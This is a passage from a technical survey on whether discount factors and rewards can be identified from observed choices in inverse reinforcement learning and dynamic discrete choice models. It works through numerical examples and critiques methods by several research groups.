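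An experimenter can reduce the problem by letting the child go about its day until the treat arrives, so that a longer delay doesn't mean more time in an empty room. With observational data, the analyst has to justify the restriction using knowledge of the setting. Abbring and Daljord consider it plausible in a prescription drug example from Finkelstein and colleagues (2015). Patients in a US insurance plan paid 25% of their drug costs until their total for the year reached $2,510, then 100% until it reached $5,726. A forward-looking patient who is close to the first threshold late in the year would cut back before reaching it. The restriction is that a given drug has the same immediate value at two spending levels below the threshold, where the patient pays the same share. It may not hold, because patients who have already spent more may be sicker and need the drug more.

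For Harold Zurcher's buses, the restriction would require equal running costs at two different mileages. Abbring and Daljord call this questionable, and it conflicts with Rust's assumption that costs rise steadily with mileage.

### Restrictions on the shape of rewards

An analyst who can't justify assuming that two rewards are equal may still know that one is at least as large as the other, and Hao and colleagues show how to use such knowledge. Economic theory often implies that a payoff rises with some variable, that it rises at a decreasing rate, or that doubling all prices doubles it. Each property can be written as a linear equation or inequality in the rewards. Since γ and a fixed reference reward determine all other rewards, the analyst can check which values of γ satisfy these conditions. Equations usually narrow γ to isolated values, while inequalities alone leave intervals. The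 requirement that r be positive, which excluded γ = 0.1 for the child, is one such inequality.

In a numerical example, Hao and colleagues model a firm that decides each period whether to operate in a market. The true discount factor γ is 0.95. With the reward for staying out fixed at zero, inequalities alone narrow γ to between 0.939 and 0.972. An equation based on homogeneity, meaning that the payoff scales in a known way with some variables, identifies γ exactly.

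They also find that an analyst can identify γ without identifying all the rewards. In another version of the model, the firm's fixed cost, entry cost and the scrap value it receives on leaving are all unknown. The analyst knows the operating profit and assumes that the costs and scrap value do not depend on the variable that shifts this profit. A firm that was already out of the market receives zero if it stays out. In the smallest example, which has 16 rewards, only γ = 0.95 is consistent with the data and all the restrictions, but two of the rewards remain free even at that value. The analyst therefore does not have to fix the reference action's reward in every state, but must know the operating profit in units of noise.

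Hao and colleagues apply the method to satellite records of corn and soybean planting in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023. Growing corn two years in a row brings in revenue now but depletes the soil, so the decision depends on the farmer's patience. They assume that the immediate payoff of planting corn after corn doesn't fall when market conditions for corn improve. For the one-third of fields that repeat corn about 40% of the time, this assumption puts the discount factor between 0.681 and 0.848 per year.

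These bounds are fragile. The data exclude γ = 0 only because these fields repeated corn slightly less often when corn was most profitable (41.6%) than when its profitability was average (43.1%). Estimating the changes in market conditions without smoothing gives an interval of 0.459 to 0.629, which doesn't overlap with the first. For the fields that almost always rotate crops, no discount factor satisfies the restriction. The researchers take this to mean that the restriction fails for those fields. They leave confidence intervals for future work.

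### Two parameters for present bias

A common model of present bias gives an immediate reward a weight of 1 and a reward t ≥ 1 periods away a weight of βδ^t. Here δ is the long-run discount factor, and β ≤ 1 is an additional factor applied to every delayed reward. Exponential discounting is the case β = 1, with δ = γ.

Choices at the three delays identify only part of this model. The log-odds of a committed wait are βδ^d R − r, so the ratio of successive differences is δ, but β and R appear only as the product βR. A child with β = 0.8, δ = 0.9 and R = 2.5 therefore waits exactly as often at every delay as a child with β = 1, δ = 0.9 and R = 2. The experimenter can distinguish them by offering both treats immediately. The first child then chooses the larger treat 81.8% of the time, and the second chooses it 73.1% of the time.

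*Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020) studies agents who choose repeatedly and correctly foresee their own future present bias. It uses two exclusion restrictions to identify two discount parameters, β and δ. The simplest example has three periods. In period 2, the agent weights the final period by βδ, so a restriction on rewards in period 2 identifies the product. In period 1, the agent discounts period 3 relative to period 2 by only δ, but knows that it will use βδ in period 2. Choices in period 1 reflect this conflict, so a restriction on rewards in that period separates the two parameters, provided the states being compared lead to sufficiently different futures.

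For a problem that ends in period T, with restrictions in periods t_a and t_b, they prove that at most (T − t_a)(T − t_b) pairs of β and δ fit. The bound requires the two polynomial equations to have no common factor, since a common factor could give them infinitely many shared solutions.

Even when the pair is unique, it is hard to estimate. Abbring and colleagues report that data can determine the product βδ precisely but β and δ individually only poorly, because the two are nearly interchangeable in the equations. They suggest looking for preference reversals instead. In Richard Thaler's example, people who prefer one apple today to two tomorrow tend to prefer two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. An agent's willingness to restrict its own future choices, for instance by locking away savings, could provide similar evidence.

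### Approaching a deadline

An approaching deadline changes the agent's future even if nobody varies the delays. If rewards stay constant over time, the date satisfies an exclusion restriction.

In the earlier example, a child can take the small treat at the start or halfway through a two-period wait. Suppose the analyst knows that the small and large treats are worth 1 and 2, and assumes that waiting has the same unknown reward w at both dates. Halfway through, the log-odds of waiting are w + 2γ − 1 = 0.8, so w = 1.8 − 2γ. The soft value at that point is 2.171 whatever γ is, because it follows from the choice probabilities there and the known value of the small treat. At the start, the log-odds of waiting are w + 2.171γ − 1 = 0.954. Substituting for w gives 0.171γ = 0.154, so γ = 0.9.

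The earlier child with γ = 0.5, who behaved the same way, needed a waiting reward of 0.87 at the start and 0.80 halfway, so assuming constant rewards rules that child out. But the evidence against γ = 0.5 is slight, because with a reward of 0.80 at both dates, the child would wait at the start 70.8% of the time instead of 72.2%.

Abbring and Daljord prove a general version for problems that end in a known period T. If the reference reward is fixed and an action has the same reward at two dates, t′ and a later one, then at most T − t′ discount factors fit. As before, this excludes the case in which the equation holds for every γ. The analyst generally needs data up to the final period, unless the reference action quickly erases the effects of earlier choices.

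Cao and colleagues' theorem on deadlines takes γ as known and uses the same variation to identify the rewards without fixing a reference reward. Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study deterministic environments, where a key condition for identification is that the environment not be periodic. For example, if an agent alternates between daytime and night-time states whatever it does, adding 1 to every daytime reward raises the value of all its options equally, so the change doesn't affect its choices at any date and can't be inferred from them.

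Both approaches to deadlines fail if rewards change over time. A child who gets hungrier during the wait values the small treat more halfway through than at the start. An analyst who assumes constant rewards would attribute the resulting change in the child's choices to the discount factor.

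## Several agents who share the same rewards

Delays and deadlines help to separate patience from rewards because they change one agent's future. Comparing agents who want the same things but differ in patience can do the same job. Suppose two children value the treats equally, and the larger one is a period away. One child waits 69.0% of the time and the other 55.0%, so their log-odds are 0.8 and 0.2. If the analyst knows that their discount factors γ are 0.9 and 0.6, then

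0.9R − r = 0.8,

0.6R − r = 0.2.

Subtracting gives 0.3R = 0.6, so R = 2 and r = 1.

### Two agents with known discount factors

Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Two agents have the same reward function and temperature but different discount factors, different transition probabilities, or both. For a given γ, each agent's policy determines the reward once its soft value function is known. Writing the reward in terms of the first agent's policy π and value v, then in terms of the second agent's π̃ and ṽ, and setting the two expressions equal gives (with λ = 1)

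log π(a|s) − log π̃(a|s) = γE[v(s′)|s,a] − γ̃Ẽ[ṽ(s′)|s,a] − v(s) + ṽ(s).

The analyst knows the left side, both discount factors, and both sets of transition probabilities. That leaves a linear system with one equation for each state and action and two unknowns for each state. The analyst can solve it for v and then use v to compute the reward.

The solution is unique, up to a constant added to every reward, if the pair of agents is "value-distinguishing". Shaping the rewards with a function w leaves the first agent's choices alone, and shaping them with some w̃ leaves the second agent's choices alone. The condition requires that the equation

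w(s) − γE[w(s′)|s,a] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s′)|s,a]

hold in every state and for every action only when w or w̃ is constant. In plain words, no change to the rewards, apart from adding the same number to all of them, may be invisible in both agents' choices.

Different discount factors alone don't guarantee this. If actions have no effect on the next state, a patient agent and an impatient one behave identically, so the second adds no information. The children satisfy the condition if each treat brings them back to the start, but not if they never return, because adding the same amount to the rewards for both options at the start then changes neither child's choices. In linear-quadratic problems, where the next state depends linearly on the action and the reward is quadratic, different discount factors are enough if the action shifts the average next state.

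A unique solution can still be hard to estimate. Cao and colleagues point out that errors in the estimated policies have a large effect when the linear system is badly conditioned, meaning that some combination of the unknowns barely affects the observed choices. With 1,000 choices from each child, the standard error of R is 0.31 when the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.6. It would be 4.8 if the discount factors were 0.9 and 0.88, because the analyst would be dividing by a difference of 0.02 instead of 0.3.

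Cao and colleagues tested the theorem on a randomly generated problem with 10 states and 5 actions, giving the algorithm exact policies instead of samples. When they gave it only the policy for γ = 0.95, the algorithm reproduced that policy almost perfectly from six random starting points but did not find the true reward. When they added the policy for γ = 0.25, it recovered the reward up to a constant from the same starting points, apart from small errors that they attribute to the optimiser.

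The theorem also allows for the case where no reward fits both agents. The test problem has 50 equations and only 20 unknowns, so false assumptions would usually produce a contradiction. The example with the children has two waiting rates and two unknowns, so a false assumption can go undetected. An analyst who wrongly thinks the second child's discount factor is 0.5 gets R = 1.5 and r = 0.55, which fit both waiting rates exactly. The theorem takes both discount factors as known, so its answer here depends on their being accurate.

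### Two children with unknown patience

Now suppose the analyst knows neither child's discount factor, γ₁ or γ₂, but observes both children at delays of one and two periods, with a committed wait.

| Child | Log-odds at one period | Log-odds at two periods |
|---|---|---|
| First (γ₁ = 0.9) | γ₁R − r = 0.8 | γ₁²R − r = 0.62 |
| Second (γ₂ = 0.6) | γ₂R − r = 0.2 | γ₂²R − r = −0.28 |

For each child, the square of γR equals R times γ²R. This eliminates the discount factors:

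(r + 0.8)² = R(r + 0.62),

(r + 0.2)² = R(r − 0.28).

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.6 + 1.2r = 0.9R. Substituting for R in the first leaves r² − 0.32r − 0.68 = 0, so r is 1 or −0.68. If r = 1, then R = 2 and the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.6. If r = −0.68, then R = −0.24 and the discount factors would be −0.5 and 2, which are both impossible. The four log-odds therefore determine all four unknowns.

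Recovering the rewards and discount factors requires data from both children at both delays. The values γ = 0.8, R = 1.125 and r = 0.1 also fit the first child's two log-odds. Discount factors of 0.8 and 0.5, with R = 2 and r = 0.8, also fit the two children's log-odds at a single delay. Watching more children at that delay would not help, because each one adds one log-odds and one unknown discount factor.

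The second delay helps because the reward for waiting that offsets a lower γ depends on the value of the next state. Suppose γ is 0.1 too low for both children. When the treat is one period away, the next state is worth 2 to each child, so a reward of 0.2 for waiting offsets the error for both. When the treat is two periods away, the next state is worth 1.8 to the first child and 1.2 to the second. The reward for the first period of waiting would then have to be 0.18 for the first child and 0.12 for the second, but the children share the same rewards.

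Maximum likelihood is consistent here but not very precise. With 1,000 trials for each child at each delay, the standard errors are 0.08 for γ₁, 0.21 for γ₂, 0.67 for R and 0.75 for r.

### Searching for discount factors that fit

Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) study the general problem in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*. In their model, K experts share a reward that depends only on the state they reach, and each expert has a different, unknown discount factor γ. One of their examples is an intensive care unit where some doctors take patients off ventilators sooner than others, which they interpret as a sign of a lower discount factor.

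For a trial set of discount factors, each softmax expert k gives the equations

log π_k(a|s) = E[r(s′)|s,a] + γ_k E[V_k(s′)|s,a] − V_k(s).

These equations are linear in the rewards and the values V_k. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are K|A||S| equations and (K + 1)|S| unknowns. Yao and colleagues collect the coefficients in a matrix Φ and the log-probabilities in a vector b. The rank of a matrix is its number of linearly independent columns. If adding b to Φ as an extra column raises the rank, no shared reward fits all the experts at these discount factors. If the rank stays at (K + 1)|S| − 1, exactly one reward fits, up to a constant.

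Yao and colleagues could check this condition for only one set of discount factors at a time, so they applied it to every combination on a grid with steps of 0.01. They used three tasks with three experts each. In a small "toy" task, the experts choose between more certain and more valuable rewards. The "big-small" task is a grid with a small reward in one corner and a larger one in another. In the "cliff" task, the shortest route to a reward runs along a drop.

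With two experts in the toy task, every pair of distinct discount factors on the grid had a reward that fitted the experts' behaviour. About 40% of these rewards led to generalisation errors above 0.5, so an agent planning with them in new environments would lose more than half of the achievable value on average. With three experts, only the true discount factors fitted in every task. Yao and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently large and varied group of experts makes both the rewards and the discount factors easier to identify.

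This conclusion is doubtful for the toy task. The experts have a real choice only in the first of its four states, because all three actions have the same effect in the others. Each expert therefore provides two log-odds, and three experts provide six. The unknowns are three discount factors and at least three rewards, so there are at least as many unknowns as log-odds.

Yao and colleagues report a rank that implies the final state keeps giving its reward. In that case, the six log-odds aren't even independent. Action 0 leads straight to the final state with probability 0.95, while actions 1 and 2 lead to intermediate states with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6. When an action fails, the expert stays where it is. The equations then imply that the difference between two experts' log-odds of action 2 over action 0 is exactly seven times the difference between their log-odds of action 1 over action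 0. Each expert after the first therefore adds only one independent log-odds and one unknown.

At λ = 1, for example, suppose three experts have discount factors of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.95 and share rewards of 0, 6, 7 and 10 for the four states. They behave exactly like experts with discount factors of about 0.23, 0.38 and 0.73 and rewards of about −10, 6.6, 12.8 and 10. A grid search with an exact rank test can easily miss such alternatives, because they rarely fall on two-decimal values. The other two tasks offer real choices in many states, so this objection doesn't apply to them.

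### When linear programming gives everyone the same patience

A standard method from Ng and Russell also works for experts who maximise perfectly. It uses linear programming to find a reward that makes the expert's action at least as good as any other in every state. Among such rewards, it selects one that maximises the total gap in value between the expert's action and the next best, minus a penalty for large rewards.

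The obvious extension adds up the gaps of all the experts and also searches over their discount factors. In the toy task it returns discount factors of 0, 1 and 1, although the last two experts behave differently. The learned reward is 10 for the final state and zero elsewhere. An expert who ignores the future strictly prefers the direct route, because its immediate value is 9.5 and that of the other routes is zero. An expert with γ = 1 doesn't mind delay and eventually reaches the final state by any route, so all three actions tie, which satisfies the requirement that the expert's action be at least as good as the others.

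The total gap is then 9.5, all of it from one expert. Another solution, with discount factors of 0, 0.35 and 1, gives every expert a strict preference, but its total gap is only about 4.4, so the extended method rejects it.

Yao and colleagues fix this by maximising the smallest gap instead of the sum. For each trial set of discount factors, one linear program finds the states and actions where the experts' choices can be strictly better, and another finds the reward with the largest minimum gap over those states and actions. An outer search uses Bayesian optimisation to choose which discount factors to try next, based on the results so far.

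### Why unknown discount factors break the entropy method

For softmax experts, Yao and colleagues start from maximum causal entropy. With γ known, this method finds the policy with the greatest discounted entropy among those that reproduce the expert's discounted feature totals. In the dual of this problem, penalties replace the constraints. The reward weights are these penalties, and solving the dual amounts to maximum likelihood. The two problems have the same optimal value (strong duality), so analysts can solve the easier one.

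Strong duality fails once the discount factors are unknown. It would require a saddle point, where no change in the discount factors raises the dual objective and no change in the reward weights lowers it. If the current weights and discount factors reproduce the experts' behaviour exactly, the dual objective equals the experts' discounted entropy. Raising one expert's discount factor makes the entropy of its later choices count more, which increases the objective. The weights may no longer reproduce that expert's behaviour, but a mismatch can only increase the objective further. A perfect fit is therefore never a saddle point if any discount factor can still be raised.

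They also show that maximising their version of the likelihood may fail to reproduce the experts' policies. This result need not apply to standard maximum likelihood, because their version multiplies the log-probability of the choice in period t by γ^t. Log-probabilities are negative, so a lower γ can raise the total simply by giving less weight to later choices.

The earlier agent picks between rewards of 1 and 0 every period, with no later effects, so its choices contain no information about γ. The expected discounted log-likelihood of those choices is −0.582/(1 − γ), which is −5.82 at γ = 0.9 and −0.582 at γ = 0. Maximising it would always give an estimate of zero. The ordinary likelihood weights all recorded choices equally and is flat in γ here, as it should be. Its expected value is always highest at the true parameters, so the negative result does not apply to it.

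Their algorithm for softmax experts again uses Bayesian optimisation to search over discount factors. For each set it tries, it fits the reward weights with an existing maximum likelihood method for known γ, then measures the duality gap, which is the difference between the values of the primal and dual problems. The score is the experts' total discounted entropy if the gap is small enough, and minus the gap otherwise.

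### How close the estimates came

The table gives the true discount factors of the softmax experts and the estimates from the entropy method. The losses are averages over 100 random environments, expressed as a share of the value an agent could achieve with the true reward.

| Task | True γ | Estimated γ | Loss, entropy method | Loss, linear programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | 0.3, 0.5, 0.95 | 0.53, 0.82, 0.98 | 21% | 0.9% |
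| Big-small | 0.1, 0.45, 0.9 | 0.30, 0.62, 0.98 | 4.0% | 3.9% |
| Cliff | 0, 0.2, 0.52 | 0, 0.31, 0.55 | 0% | 0% |

(Yao and colleagues give the lowest discount factor in the big-small task as 0.1 in one place and 0 in another.)

Yao and colleagues emphasise that both methods rank the experts correctly by patience. The estimated discount factors are much less accurate, and none of the nine is below the true value. The scoring rule probably contributes to this upward bias. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm accepts any fit within a tolerance. Among accepted fits, it selects for higher entropy, which favours higher discount factors.

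In the toy task, the entropy method also reverses the order of the two intermediate rewards, learning 4.2 and 3.1 where the true values are 6 and 7. Its 21% loss is no better than the naive linear program's. The improved linear program does much better on new environments, but perfect maximisers reveal less about their patience. For instance, under the true toy reward, the first expert's policy is optimal for any γ below about 0.43.

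### Testing whether the agents really share rewards

Everything so far depends on the agents having the same rewards and the same amount of noise. An aggressive doctor may be impatient, as Yao and colleagues suggest, but may also worry less about having to put a patient back on the ventilator.

If the second child in the example had the same rewards and patience as before but twice the temperature, its log-odds would halve to 0.1 and −0.14. An analyst who assumed equal temperatures would solve the same equations and get R = 1.24, r = 0.22 and discount factors of 0.82 and 0.26. The fit would be perfect and every value plausible, but the second child would look far less patient than it is. The analyst would make a similar error, getting discount factors of 0.87 and 0.33, if the temperatures were equal but the second child valued the larger treat at only 1.5.

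Some violations are detectable. For example, if the second child has half the first child's temperature, its log-odds double to 0.4 and −0.56, and no discount factors between 0 and 1 fit all four log-odds.

A third delay allows a more reliable test, because each child's choices alone then determine that child's γ, R and r. If the children share rewards and noise, their estimates of R and r should agree. If they share only the rewards, R and r should differ between them by a common factor. For example, one child's treats might appear to be worth 2 and 1, and the other's 1 and 0.5.

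This test needs far more data than the estimates it is meant to check. With 1,000 trials at each of three delays, the first child's choices alone give a standard error of 0.86 for that child's discount factor. The standard error is 0.08 when the analyst assumes shared rewards and uses both children's choices at two delays, and most of that precision comes from the assumption.

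## Estimating both at once from simulated paths

Comparing agents helps only if the analyst knows they have the same reward function. In *Estimation of Discount Factor in a Model-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework*, Giwa and Lee (2021) try to estimate the reward and the discount factor γ together from the recorded paths of one agent in one environment. Xu and colleagues point out that most algorithms assume γ is known, and Giwa and Lee believed their method was the first in inverse reinforcement learning to estimate both.

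Giwa and Lee estimate the reward and γ together, using path-level softmax and a reward function that doesn't change over time and is linear in known features. With action-level softmax and unrestricted rewards, this would fail because the likelihood is flat in γ.

### The likelihood and its gradients

The reward of state s is θ·φ(s), where φ(s) lists the state's features and θ their weights. A path τ that visits s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on has the discounted total

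U(τ) = Σ_t γ^t θ·φ(s_t),

and its probability is exp(U(τ))/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(U) over all possible paths. For N recorded paths, the average log-likelihood is

ℓ(θ, γ) = (1/N) Σ_n U(τ_n) − log Z.

Giwa and Lee derive this formula by maximising entropy. Yao and colleagues showed that the duality behind that derivation fails when γ is unknown. But an analyst can instead assume the formula as a model of behaviour and maximise its likelihood over both θ and γ.

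Each gradient is an average over the recorded paths minus the average that the model expects:

∂ℓ/∂θ = observed average of Σ_t γ^t φ(s_t) − expected average of the same sum,

∂ℓ/∂γ = observed average of Σ_t tγ^(t−1) θ·φ(s_t) − expected average of the same sum.

The sum in the second line is the rate at which a path's total grows with γ, and rewards at date 0 contribute nothing to it. If the agent collects more reward at later dates than the model predicts, the gradient is positive, so the estimate of γ rises. The algorithm starts from random values of θ and γ and moves both a small step along their gradients in each of a fixed number of iterations.

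To keep γ strictly between 0 and 1, Giwa and Lee add a penalty to its gradient, which they call λ although it is unrelated to temperature. Adding a constant at every step would bias the estimate, because the search would stop where the slope of ℓ equals minus the penalty instead of zero. They report that penalties from −5 to 15 make no difference unless γ is close to 0 or 1. The penalty presumably acts only there, although their formula doesn't show this.

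### Three simulated tasks

For each test, Giwa and Lee chose a reward and a discount factor, computed the optimal policy, sampled paths from it and ran their estimator on those paths.

Grid-World is a 5 × 5 grid where the agent can stay put or move in four directions, and a move goes the intended way with probability 0.7. In Mountain-Car, an underpowered car must back up one slope to gain enough momentum to climb the other. Giwa and Lee divide its position and velocity into 20 bands each. Object-World is a grid with coloured objects. A cell has a positive reward if it lies within three cells of the first colour and two of the second, a negative reward if it meets only the first condition, and zero otherwise. This reward isn't linear in the features, so the fitted reward can only approximate it.

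| Task | States | Paths | True γ | Estimated γ | Typical error in γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid-World, sparse rewards | 25 | not reported | not reported | 0.01 too low | within 0.02 |
| Grid-World, dense rewards | 25 | 150 | 0.80 | 0.79 | within 0.03 |
| Grid-World, dense rewards | 25 | 240 | 0.80 | 0.80 | within 0.03 |
| Mountain-Car | 400 | not reported | 0.55 and 0.95 | 0.55 and 0.95 | not reported |
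| Object-World | 121 | 200 | 0.45 and 0.88 | 0.45 and 0.89 | within 0.02 |

A reward is sparse if it is zero in most states and dense if it is nonzero in most. With sparse rewards in Grid-World, the learned policy differed from the agent's in at most two cells. In Object-World, the learned reward was most accurate where the true reward was not negative.

These errors are small, but the table contains only a few examples. Giwa and Lee say they left out most of their results for brevity, and they give no standard errors. They cite the improvement from 0.79 to 0.80 as evidence that more data help. But going from 150 to 240 paths should reduce sampling error by only about a fifth, so a change of 0.01 in one example could easily be chance. They acknowledge that the effect of sample size needs further study. A second paper, *A Marginal Log-Likelihood Approach for the Estimation of Discount Factors*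 (2021), addresses estimating discount factors for several experts.

### Are sparse rewards enough?

Giwa and Lee note that the softmax likelihood adds another ambiguity to inverse reinforcement learning, because different combinations of θ and γ can give the recorded paths the same likelihood. They note that a common remedy is to fix some of the parameters, and argue on this basis that a sparse reward is less prone to the problem. They conclude that with a sparse reward, the maximum likelihood estimates of both the reward and γ converge to the true values as the sample grows. They do not claim this for dense rewards, and they suggest future work on how far the parameters are identifiable, especially in that case.

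Fixing parameters helps. For example, knowing that a particular state is worth zero rules out adding the same amount to every reward. But it may not be enough to identify γ.

Suppose only one state has a reward, the analyst knows which one, and the agent can reach it only at date 2. The agent chooses between a path that goes there and one that doesn't. The log-odds of taking the rewarded path are γ²r. With γ = 0.8 and r = 2 they are 1.28, so the agent takes that path 78.2% of the time. An agent with γ = 0.4 and r = 8 takes it equally often. If the agent can reach the only rewarded state at just one date t, the data identify only γ^t r. A nonzero reward can't be sparser than this, so sparsity does not guarantee convergence.

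### Visiting the same state at different dates

The rewards can also be dense and γ still identifiable. Suppose an agent starts in a hallway, spends date 1 in room A or room B, and spends date 2 in either room again. Room A is worth 3 and room B is worth 1. The total for a path is the sum of one term for each date, so path-level softmax treats the two choices as independent. With γ = 0.8, the log-odds of choosing room A are

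γ(3 − 1) = 1.6 at date 1,

γ²(3 − 1) = 1.28 at date 2.

The agent is in room A 83.2% of the time at date 1 and 78.2% at date 2. Dividing the second log-odds by the first gives γ = 0.8, and dividing the first by γ gives a reward difference of 2. The level of the rewards is unknown because adding the same amount to both rewards raises every path's total equally. Maximum likelihood is therefore consistent for γ and for the reward difference, as long as that difference isn't zero.

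Looking for a sparse reward would not improve on this. The analyst could set one room's reward to zero by choosing rewards of 2 and 0, or of 0 and −2. These choices are equally sparse and fit the data equally well, but neither is the true reward.

γ is identifiable because the agent can collect the same reward at different dates. In Grid-World, paths start from random cells and can enter a given cell at many dates, so the path-level model has plenty of variation in timing whether the rewards are sparse or dense.

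The rewards also have to stay constant. If they could change between dates, a γ of 0.5 would fit the data just as well, with a difference between the rooms of 3.2 at date 1 and 5.12 at date 2. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the work of Cao and colleagues by proving that, for entropy-regularised agents with rewards that can vary over time, even the complete distribution of paths determines the rewards only up to shaping and changes on paths that never occur. Recording whole paths instead of separate choices therefore does not remove the ambiguity.

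This way of identifying γ also relies on path-level softmax's assumption that later choices are noisier. An action-level agent would have log-odds of 2 at both dates, so an analyst who fitted the path-level model to its choices would conclude that γ is 1.

Two dates provide little information even when the path-level model is correct. With 240 paths, the standard error is 0.13 for γ and 0.50 for the reward difference. Longer paths provide more information, but each extra date adds less as γ^t approaches zero.

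### The likelihood is not concave

Giwa and Lee follow Reverdy and Leonard in saying that identification and concavity together guarantee convergence. They claim without proof that ℓ is concave in θ and γ together if all rewards are non-negative and bounded, and that if some rewards are negative, adding a positive constant to all of them makes ℓ concave.

Zheng's (2023) master's thesis, *Learning the Discount Factor in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examines whether ℓ is jointly concave in θ and γ. Zheng confirms that ℓ is concave in θ when γ is fixed, but can't determine the sign of the other second derivatives, which depend on the recorded paths. Zheng also proves that the discounted total U is neither convex nor concave. In the simplest case, U = γr, the matrix of second derivatives has zeros on the diagonal and ones off it, so its eigenvalues are 1 and −1. Because ℓ also contains log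 Z, this result doesn't show whether ℓ can be jointly concave, and Zheng leaves that question open.

An example with two paths shows that the claim is false. One path reaches a state worth r at date 1 and the other collects nothing, so the log-odds of taking the first are γr. If the true values are γ = 0.8 and r = 2, the expected log-likelihood is at its maximum along the hyperbola γr = 1.6. As in the waiting example, it is lower midway between any two points on this curve, so it isn't jointly concave. The rewards here are already non-negative, and adding a constant to them doesn't restore concavity. If the paths are equally long, the constant raises both totals by the same amount and cancels in the log-odds.

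Concavity can also fail when γ is identifiable. In the two-room example, with the reward difference fixed at its true value of 2, the expected log-likelihood as a function of γ alone is convex below about 0.16 and concave above that. Zheng found a similar shape in field data on monkeys, where the likelihood was convex for γ up to about 0.6.

Without concavity, the search for the maximum can get stuck. Suppose the search in the two-room example begins at γ = 0.5, with rewards of 1 for room A and 2 for room B. These rewards are in the wrong order, so the model predicts that the agent will favour room B, when it actually favours room A. Lowering γ improves the fit because it makes the mistaken rewards matter less. If the search takes small steps along the gradients, γ reaches zero before the rewards can switch order, and the search gets stuck there.

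If a penalty stops γ at 0.01, the rewards keep moving in the right direction, but nearly a hundred times more slowly than at the start. An algorithm with a fixed number of iterations could easily stop before it recovers. Giwa and Lee draw their starting weights at random, between −1 and 1 in Mountain-Car and between 0 and 1 in the other tasks, so some searches will begin with rewards in the wrong order.

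A safer method is to fit θ separately for each value of γ on a grid and keep the pair with the highest likelihood. Each fit is a concave problem. Plotting the best log-likelihood against γ also shows whether some values fit the data better than others. If only one state is rewarded and the agent can reach it at only one date, the plot is flat for all γ above zero, provided the reward can be as large as needed.

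### Correcting the gradients

Computing the expected averages in the gradients requires the probability that the agent is in each state at each date. The maximum entropy algorithm on which Giwa and Lee build adds up the visits to a state over all dates, which is enough only when there is no discounting. In the two-room example, an agent that visits room A and then room B visits room A once, and so does an agent that visits them in the opposite order. But with γ = 0.8, the discounted number of visits to room A is 0.8 for the first agent and 0.64 for the second.

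Zheng finds several minor errors of notation in the original gradients and a more serious error in an algorithm from Giwa's doctoral thesis, which accompanies the paper. The corrected version records visits separately for each date. It starts with the observed distribution of initial states and then applies the recursion

P_{t+1}(s′) = Σ P_t(s) π(a|s) P(s′|s,a),

where the sum is over all states s and actions a. The gradients weight each P_t(s) by γ^t or tγ^(t−1).

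The corrected algorithm still uses an approximation, because its policy π is an action-level softmax that is the same at every date. Zheng illustrates the difference with an agent that starts at node 1, makes at most two moves and has γ = 0.1. It can move between nodes 1 and 2 for no reward, or from either one to node 3, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode.

| Path | Path-level softmax | Constant action-level policy |
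|---|---|---|
| Node 1, then node 3 | 56.4% | 70.5% |
| Node 1, node 2, node 3 | 22.9% | 20.8% |
| Node 1, node 2, node 1 | 20.7% | 8.7% |

The probabilities differ because the reward at the second date counts for only 0.1 in the path-level model. With one move left at node 2, the agent therefore goes to node 3 with probability 0.525, compared with 0.731 under action-level softmax.

Zheng proves a general version of this for deterministic environments with a fixed starting state. A path's path-level probability is proportional to the product of its action-level choice probabilities, each raised to the power γ^t, where the action-level policy depends on how many dates remain. Because γ^t shrinks over time, and raising probabilities to a smaller power brings them closer together, later choices look noisier.

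Zheng nevertheless uses the constant policy, which is easier to compute, and says that exact path probabilities would require listing every possible path. In fact, the analyst can compute Z without such a list by working backwards. Let W_t(s) be the total weight of all the ways a path can continue from state s at date t. It equals 1 when the path is over, and before that

W_t(s) = Σ exp(γ^t r(s,a)) W_{t+1}(s′),

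where the sum is over actions and s′ is the state to which each action leads. The value of W at the start is Z. In Zheng's example, the weight at node 2 with one move left is e^0.1 + 1 = 2.105. At the start, the total is therefore e × 1 + 1 × 2.105 = 4.823, which is the sum of the weights of the three paths. If transitions are random, the analyst replaces W_{t+1}(s′) with its average over the next state.

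The computation grows linearly with path length, whereas the number of paths usually grows exponentially. The same weights give the exact choice probabilities for each date. Using these probabilities in place of the constant policy in Zheng's recursion makes the gradients exact too.

### Paths from an optimal agent

The experiments also have a problem that better gradients do not solve. Giwa and Lee sampled their paths from an optimal policy, but a proof that maximum likelihood is consistent assumes that the fitted model produced the data.

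If the agent in the two-room example always picks the best option and its moves always succeed, it spends both dates in room A on every path. The fitted reward difference then grows without limit, which is the separation problem from one-shot choices. In that limit, any γ above zero fits equally well.

Now suppose that each move fails 30% of the time and leaves the agent in the other room. The agent is then in room A 70% of the time at both dates. The path-level model fits this as softmax noise with log-odds of log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. Because the log-odds are the same at both dates, the estimate of γ approaches 1 as the sample grows, even if the agent's true discount factor is 0.8 or 0.3.

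An optimal policy can also stay the same over a wide range of discount factors. Giwa and Lee's introductory example has five states. State 4 is worth 1 and state 5 is worth 10, but the route to state 5 passes through state 2, worth −8, and state 3, worth 0. Under the optimal policy for γ = 0.35, the agent goes straight from state 1 to state 4. When they fit a reward to this behaviour assuming γ = 0.9, the fitted reward makes the route to state 5 optimal. They take this as evidence that using the wrong discount factor leads to the wrong policy.

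But if each action leads to the state in its label, as the listed policies suggest, the longer route is better under the true reward only when

−8 + 10γ² > 1,

or when γ is above about 0.95. An agent with the true reward and γ = 0.9 would therefore go to state 4 as well. The fitted reward must be at fault here, since an assumed γ of 0.9 is compatible with the observed behaviour. And because agents with γ = 0.35 and γ = 0.9 follow the same paths, no estimator could tell them apart from these data, even if it knew the true reward.

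Sparse rewards can make this worse. If a grid has one rewarded cell and moves always succeed, an optimal agent takes a shortest route to that cell for any γ above zero. Maximum likelihood theory therefore doesn't explain why the estimates in the experiments came within 0.02 or 0.03 of the true values. Sampling paths from the fitted model would have more directly tested the claim that the estimates converge.

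### Rewards that change rarely or share a few features

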